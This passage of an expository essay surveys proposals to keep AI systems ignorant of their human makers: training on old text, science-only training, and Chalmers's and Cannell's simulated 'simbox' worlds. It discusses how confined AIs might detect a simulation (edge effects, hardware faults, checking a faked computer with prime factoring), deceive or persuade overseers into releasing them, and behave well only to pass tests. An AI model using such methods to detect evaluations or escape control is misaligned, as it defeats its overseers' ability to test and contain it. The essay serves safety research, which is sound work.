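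It probably also has the idea of an artificial being with a human maker. Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* appeared in 1818, and Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, which introduced the word "robot", in 1920. In the world that talkie's training text describes, people write all the letters and build all the machines. If it ever concluded that somebody had made it, it would need little further evidence to guess that humans had. Moving the cutoff further back would not change this, because people have always written about people.

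Training only on old text also makes a model less capable. Levine and colleagues trained a second model with the same design and amount of computation as talkie, but on modern web text. The two did about equally well on basic language and arithmetic, but talkie did worse on questions testing knowledge. Removing the questions that nobody could have answered in 1930 closed only about half of that gap.

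Levine and colleagues planned to release a larger model, about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-3 from 2020, in the summer of 2026. In September their announcement still described it as a plan. They estimate that more than a trillion tokens of old text are available, enough to train a model similar to the original ChatGPT. Such a model would learn more from each document the filter missed.

### Mathematics and science without people

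To keep a system from learning about people at all, its makers would have to leave nearly all ordinary writing out of its training data. In *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), Kumar and Garrabrant called for more work on systems that form no model of human beings. In 2020 the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger described a version of this called "STEM AI". Its developers would train a system only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics, and would inspect the network to check that it was not modeling anything outside its sandbox.

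Kumar and Garrabrant's main reason for this approach is that people can check such a system more reliably. Suppose a system designs a city's public transport, and experts find the design convincing. If the system knows nothing about people, it can hardly have aimed to convince them, so the design is probably good. If it knows what experts like, the design may only look good. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this with exams. A student who has studied the subject and one who has studied past papers may get the same mark, but the second student's mark is weaker evidence of what they know.

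Their other main reason is the harm a faulty system can do if it understands people. It can use this understanding to deceive its operators. The worst outcomes they can imagine come from systems that know what humans value but pursue it wrongly. In both arguments, they want little mutual information between what the system knows and what humans think and want. They also mention that a very detailed model of a person might be able to suffer.

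#### Whether it would be useful

AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, shows that a system can be very useful to scientists without understanding people. But it is a narrow program, like Deep Blue, and lacks the concepts needed to reason about its makers. The proposals are about systems that can reason generally, and training on human writing is by far the easiest known way to build them. Kumar and Garrabrant accept that modelling humans may be the best way to perform well on many tasks.

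They also doubt that people could state their wishes precisely enough. Anyone who writes down a goal for a transport system will forget something, such as that passengers dislike waiting in the rain, and an AI that knows nothing about passengers can't supply what is missing. An AI trained this way couldn't handle Hana's invoices at all. Even with a perfect theorem prover, people would still have to work out how to use its theorems to bring about a better future.

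How developers train the system matters as much as the problems they train it on. If a program checks each proof and reports only whether it is valid, the system learns little about people from the result. If people also judge the reasoning, their judgements carry information about how they think, as the modern judge's ratings did for talkie. Judging the reasoning helps developers catch faults early, so they would have to give up some oversight to keep the system ignorant. How serious that loss is depends on whether one thinks a system that knows its overseers is more dangerous than one that nobody has overseen closely.

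#### Human traces in abstract problems

A library of mathematics and science contains many clues about its authors. Theorems are named after them, numbers are in base ten, and times are in seconds, a unit originally defined as a fraction of Earth's day. Developers could remove most of these clues by translating everything into a formal notation.

Leaving the makers out of the training data does not remove the information carried by their choice of problems. Kumar and Garrabrant point out that even highly abstract puzzles contain some information about whoever designed them. Scientific data contains more. For example, AlphaFold learned from a public collection of protein structures that has more entries from humans than from any other species. A general reasoner trained on the same collection, with all the labels removed, might infer that its makers were unusually interested in one organism.

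Small traces add up if there are many of them. Suppose that humans are only 1 per cent more likely than some other kind of maker to pose each problem in a set, independently of the rest. After 1,000 problems, the odds in favour of humans have grown by a factor of

1.01¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 21,000.

A system trained only on mathematics would struggle to do this calculation, because it has no obvious way to learn what each kind of maker finds interesting. It could more easily notice that the problems are far from a random sample of all true statements, and infer that something had selected them.

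Kumar and Garrabrant give the example of a system that learns in a virtual environment generated by a program, rather than from a library, and is less likely to form models of people.

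## Raising a system in a simulated world that does not mention its makers

A program could generate a whole world for a system to grow up in, giving it a body, neighbours and problems to solve. Everything the system learned would come from that world, and the system's makers could leave themselves out of it.

### Chalmers's leakproof singularity

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, considers what might happen if machines designed more intelligent machines, which then did the same. He argues that developers should first create such systems inside simulated worlds, where they could act freely without affecting ours. People could watch how the systems behaved in many environments before letting any out. In the ideal version, which he calls the leakproof singularity, the laws of the simulated world allow no action that leads outside. He contrasts this with *The Matrix*, a film in which people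 leave a simulated world by taking a red pill.

Chalmers then concludes that a truly leakproof version is "impossible, or at least pointless". A system is useful or interesting to people only if it affects them, and even watching it lets some information out. The people who watch it also decide whether to release it. A superintelligence, which he defines as at least as far beyond the cleverest human as that human is beyond a mouse, could persuade them to let it out by describing the diseases it would cure. If it had read human books, it might not even need to talk to them, because it could work out human psychology and behave in ways that made them want to release it.

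Preventing escape depends on stopping information from leaking in. Developers would have to avoid talking to the system or giving it texts about people, and minimise both quirks in the world's design and any hint that somebody designed it. Chalmers accepts that some information gets in anyway, because people design the world and its inhabitants can draw inferences from the design. In a footnote, he imagines an "unintelligent design" movement among them that looks for evidence of their creators' weaknesses. Even without such evidence, a superintelligence could prepare plans for various possible designers. Chalmers thinks it would almost certainly escape if it wanted to, but he still recommends simulated worlds for earlier and weaker systems.

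Chalmers changed little of this when he answered 26 commentaries in *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012). Roman Yampolskiy, one of the commentators, had connected the leakproof world with Lampson's confinement problem and argued that developers should never release the AI. Chalmers praised the analysis but doubted the conclusion. He argued that somebody will probably build an unconfined system eventually, so it would be better if the first one were benign.

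Another commentator, Jesse Prinz, suggested that humans probably already live in a simulation and that its creators will destroy humanity before it becomes dangerous. Chalmers replied that most simulations would probably run unobserved, perhaps millions at a time overnight, and that the creators would collect statistics at the end. He considers observed simulations the most likely to leak. If Hana reads only one number from each world in the morning, the inhabitants have much less chance to influence her than if she watches them all day.

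### Cannell's simulation sandboxes

Cannell (2022), in *LOVE in a simbox is all you need*, proposes using simulated worlds to test designs for AI minds. "Simbox" is short for simulation sandbox, and the tests are meant to find designs that grow up to be both intelligent and altruistic. The simplest simbox would be a text adventure, a more advanced one would resemble the building game Minecraft, and the most elaborate would be a complete fantasy world. A full test would go roughly like this:

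1. Agents grow up in the world and learn to survive, cooperate and compete.
2. One of them gains enough magical power to decide the world's fate.
3. It has to choose between bringing the other agents back to life and giving them power, at the cost of its own life, and keeping power for ever at their expense.
4. Panels of human judges score how well its behaviour served the others. Simple AI programs learn to predict these scores, so that developers can run more tests.
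5. The developers compare designs and train the best one again in the real world.

An agent that knew about the test might make the generous choice only to pass it. Cannell therefore wants to limit the inhabitants' knowledge to what people knew before modern technology. They would have no concept of computation or simulation, and their senses would suit the physics of their own world. He argues that an agent raised in a cartoon would have no more reason to accept our reality than we have to accept a world with four dimensions of space.

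Leaving out computers also stops the inhabitants from building machines that the simulation would have to run. Magic replaces technology, so the judges can still see how inventive the agents are. A spell might stand in for a nuclear weapon or for copying a mind onto a computer.

Information is meant to flow almost entirely outwards. Most agents spend their whole lives in one world. If an agent offers little benefit for its risk, the developers take out only a few bits, such as its score. They would take out everything an agent had learned only if the expected benefit was high enough. The judges can read the agents' thoughts and memories, but their verdicts do not appear in the world, so an agent can't learn to please them. This resembles the "no read up" rule, with the judges at the high level.

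Cannell dismisses inhabitants waking up and hacking their way out as "bad sci-fi". He worries more about religion, because an agent that expects a god to reward good behaviour after death has a reason to behave well whatever its values are. Humans have arrived at such beliefs many times. He therefore wants writers to create religions without divine judgement, or with judgement based on something unrelated to kindness. One of his examples is an Aztec paradise for people killed by drowning, lightning or certain diseases.

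An inhabitant could therefore come to believe that its makers were watching and judging it, without having received any information about them. The belief would be true by luck, but it could still spoil the test.

### A world run by the Game of Life

The simplest case is a world that follows the rules of the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway invented in 1970. The world is a grid of square cells, each alive or dead. At every step, a live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are. All other cells die or stay dead. Patterns of cells can move, copy themselves and compute, so the grid could in principle contain intelligent inhabitants.

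Suppose Hana fills an enormous grid by tossing a coin for each cell, then waits for intelligent life to evolve. No real computer could run this for long enough, but the example shows what the inhabitants could learn.

Inhabitants of a cellular automaton like Conway's Game of Life could discover all of their physics if they could observe single cells. A cell's next state depends only on whether it is alive now and on how many of its neighbours are alive, from none to eight. This gives 2 × 9 = 18 cases, each with one of two results, so 18 bits describe the whole law. The inhabitants would know it after seeing every case once.

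The inhabitants can learn very little about Hana from the law. There are 2¹⁸ = 262,144 laws of this form, so her choice carries at most 18 bits of information about her. It probably carries far fewer, because a very different creature looking for a law that produces interesting patterns might well choose the same one. The coin tosses carry no information about her. The inhabitants would also learn nothing from her keeping this grid and deleting the lifeless ones, since they could never have found themselves in a lifeless one.

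Like the inhabitants of any deterministic program, they also could not learn how fast Hana's computer runs or whether she has paused it. A world that obeyed Conway's rules without anyone running it would look the same to them as the one Hana runs, so their observations would give them no evidence for or against a maker. They could still think of the possibility of a maker, because they could build computers out of cells and use them to simulate smaller worlds.

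The edge of the grid could reveal more about its maker. Suppose that Hana joins opposite edges, so that anything leaving on the right comes back on the left. A glider, a five-cell pattern that moves one cell diagonally every four steps, would return to its starting point after 4*n* steps on an *n*-by-*n* grid if unobstructed. If it returned after 4,000,000 steps, the inhabitants would know that their world was 1,000,000 cells wide. They might then suspect a maker who counts in tens, whereas a width of 1,048,576, or 2²⁰, would suggest a binary computer.

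Hardware faults could also be evidence. If a memory error switched a dead cell on, the inhabitants would see a cell come alive in violation of their world's laws. One such event might look like a rare exception, but if the errors always affected whole rows of 64 neighbouring cells, the inhabitants could infer something about how the machine stores the grid.

Hana would learn little of practical use from watching life evolve at random. To test her own AI, she would have to translate its network into a pattern of cells and put it in the grid. A pattern with 1,000 prescribed cells has a 1 in 2¹⁰⁰⁰ chance of appearing at any given place in a random start, and a neural network would need far more cells. An inhabitant that found such a pattern, with no history that could have produced it, would have excellent evidence that somebody had put it there, and the AI could find the same evidence by studying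 itself.

### Limits and faults in a richer world

A fantasy world contains many more than 18 bits of human choices, and it needs shortcuts to run. Cannell would have the program work out details only where an agent is looking, as many video games do. A careful inhabitant could leave one hourglass running in an empty room, watch another, and then compare them. If the program only estimates what happens in the empty room, their readings might differ.

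Cannell's cartoon argument applies here. Inhabitants who had always lived with such hourglasses might accept that sand falls differently when nobody is watching, because they would have no other world to compare with their own. But a law of nature that depends on whether somebody is watching is odd, and it could lead them to ask what keeps track of that.

A more basic clue comes from where the inhabitants' minds run. Chalmers points out that it takes less computation to simulate a world with simple physics and run the agents' minds in separate programs. If the inhabitants then examined their own bodies, they would presumably find no brains, and would probably conclude that mind and matter are separate. Another commentator, Richard Brown, noted that this could happen even if the inhabitants were not conscious. Chalmers agreed and suggested the name "process dualism", because different processes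 run mind and matter. The inhabitants would be right, and they would have learned that part of what controls their behaviour lies outside the world they can see. Cannell wants to run the minds separately for safety, because he can then leave out any physics that could support computers.

*Blog post review* (McCluskey, 2022) describes a dilemma about the size of the simulated world. If the world seems to contain few resources, an AI may be less ambitious there than it would be in ours, which makes the test less informative. If it seems to contain enough for a computer the size of a planet, the AI may try to build one, which the simulation can't run. McCluskey expects the developers' computer would probably have to shut the world down at that point.

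Faking a large computer is difficult because an inhabitant could give it a problem that is hard to solve but easy to check. For example, recovering two large primes from their product can take an enormous amount of work, but checking them takes a single multiplication. The program running the world would have to do this work or give a wrong answer, which the inhabitant could detect. The makers could instead plant a false memory of a successful check. But if the inhabitant had used the supposed primes in many other calculations, the makers would have to falsify those too.

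Agents without computers could not set such a test, though they could still find other clues. Cannell estimates that a cluster of 1,000 graphics processors could run 100 to 1,000 agents at normal speed or faster, but only if they shared most of their memory. He suggests putting 100 copies of one mind in 100 separate worlds, where each copy would learn almost 100 times faster than expected. Each copy might experience events from the other worlds as dreams, which he thinks could be useful for training. An agent that kept dreaming of skills it had never practised, and woke to find it had them, would have reason to suspect that other worlds existed.

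Cannell's main answer to such worries is that the agents would not be clever or knowledgeable enough to draw the right conclusions. He argues that if the great mathematician John von Neumann had grown up in a village in 400 BC, he might have become a Plato, but would more likely have become a farmer. In a footnote, Cannell accepts that a superintelligence could perhaps infer the rough shape of the outer world from one short lifetime of observation, but he thinks it would need about as much computing power as human civilisation has, and that somebody would notice.

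This is a fair argument about escape, but an AI would need much less knowledge to suspect that it has a maker than to escape. Cannell mentions that, long before computers existed, Plato vaguely anticipated the idea of a simulated world and some Gnostics, members of ancient religious movements, believed in an early version of it.

### What the judges pass back

The judges' verdicts do not enter the simulated world during a run, but the developers use them to decide which designs to keep. After many rounds, the designs would reflect what the judges like.

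This doesn't necessarily make the agents aware of the judges. The pattern on a moth's wings contains information about the eyesight of birds, because birds ate the moths they could see, but the moth can't use the pattern to work out what a bird is. An agent could similarly inherit a tendency to behave as judges prefer without knowing that judges exist. The tendency would still distort the test, because the developers could no longer tell whether they had selected for altruism or for looking altruistic to Hana.

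Cannell's plan also includes more direct transfers. Developers would train some agents, find the parts of their networks that represent what others want, and build those parts into later agents. A part taken from a trained network carries some of what the network learned, possibly including things the developers had not noticed.

He also suggests that people might control characters in the world to guide the agents' early training, which he calls "divine intervention". An agent taught this way has talked to one of its makers. If Hana played a wizard who answered questions only between nine and six on weekdays, her pupils would soon know her working hours, even if they didn't know the reason for them.

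### Whether ignorance makes the test misleading

McCluskey thinks researchers could probably stop AIs from breaking out of simboxes if that were their top priority, but is moderately worried about what happens when they trade it off against other goals, such as realism. A small village might be enough to reveal many types of psychopathy, but developers would need a larger society to find out how an AI treats people outside its own group. McCluskey sees promise in the proposal but expects it to fail by default, because the computing costs would make it uncompetitive or lead developers to release systems after too little testing.

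Byrnes (2022), in *My take on Jacob Cannell’s take on AGI safety*, argues that hiding the idea of computation from the agents helps to contain them but also makes their world less like ours. The same training method might produce agents that are kind in a world without computers and dangerous in one that has them. An agent that learns what a computer is might reinterpret everything it cares about, including whether a copy of a person is a person. Byrnes thinks that change would be hard to predict and risky to test in a simbox.

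Cannell replied that people born in AD 2000 seem to be about as well aligned as people born at the start of the first millennium, so any useful alignment method for AI should survive a similar change in knowledge. The comparison is reassuring only if an AI's values would be as stable as a human's, which is part of what the test is supposed to establish. It also covers only the change in knowledge. An agent released from a simbox would discover that its whole world had been a test, which did not happen to the people in Cannell's comparison.

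Byrnes still considers simbox testing an excellent idea. He would use it mainly as an extra layer of protection, to check designs that developers already have good theoretical reasons to trust.

### Contact and use

The inhabitants can remain unaware of their makers if they are left alone and the developers only read a score after the world has ended, but not if they have to work on problems from our world. A request for a vaccine, like the question about the feverish child, would have to describe the human body, even if Hana disguised it as a request to lift a curse.

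Cannell's plan mostly avoids this problem because it uses the simbox only to choose a design. The developers would then train the final system from scratch in the real world, where it would learn about people in the usual way.

He does describe one kind of direct contact with the inhabitants. At the end of a test, the developers could take the losing agents out of several worlds, including agents that had died, and ask which winner's world they would like to live in. This would be a good way to find out how each winner had treated the others. But the agents would learn from the question that there were several worlds and that somebody outside could choose between them, so the developers would have to erase that memory before using them in another test that depended on their ignorance.

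### Why today's language models cannot be the inhabitants

Filling a simulated world with existing language models would be much easier than raising a new system there, but those models have already learned about computers, AI companies and *The Matrix*. A developer could tell one that it was a baker in a medieval village, and it would probably play the part convincingly. Its weights would still contain what it had learned, though, so it could already explain why the village might look artificial.

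*Situational awareness example* (2023) describes sessions at AI Safety Camp, a research programme, in which participants used GPT-4 and an older OpenAI model to write characters and prompted them to realise that they were in a simulation. The organisers called the output rough and did not consider it conclusive enough for their main write-up. Even a clear success would have shown little about whether a system can infer its situation from a simulated world, because the models had been trained on many stories in which characters make this discovery.

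The agents that realized in 2026 that their island or workplace was simulated did so without such encouragement, after noticing stray files or an odd clock. But they too had learned about experiments and computers from human text. Agents raised entirely in those worlds might have noticed the same clues without concluding that they were in a simulation.

A newly trained agent could also pick up human knowledge from language models that run the world around it. In Cannell's simplest simbox, a language model describes the surroundings and responds to everything the agents do. In the more elaborate ones, models would use human-written texts to fill in landscapes, cities and minor characters. If an agent asked an innkeeper whether anything exists beyond the sky, the answer would draw on all the text the model was trained on. Cannell would allow some human information in, but wants developers to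 filter out modern knowledge and anything else that doesn't fit the world. They would face the same difficulties as with filtering training data, and would also have to check everything the model generated during the run.

Even a perfect filter of this kind would leave the inhabitants with a good idea of what people are like. Cannell hopes to teach the agents altruism by giving them human-like bodies and having them grow up among others, learn to predict what those others want, and reasonably think of themselves as human. An agent that began to suspect somebody had made its world would probably imagine a maker rather like itself, which would be largely correct.
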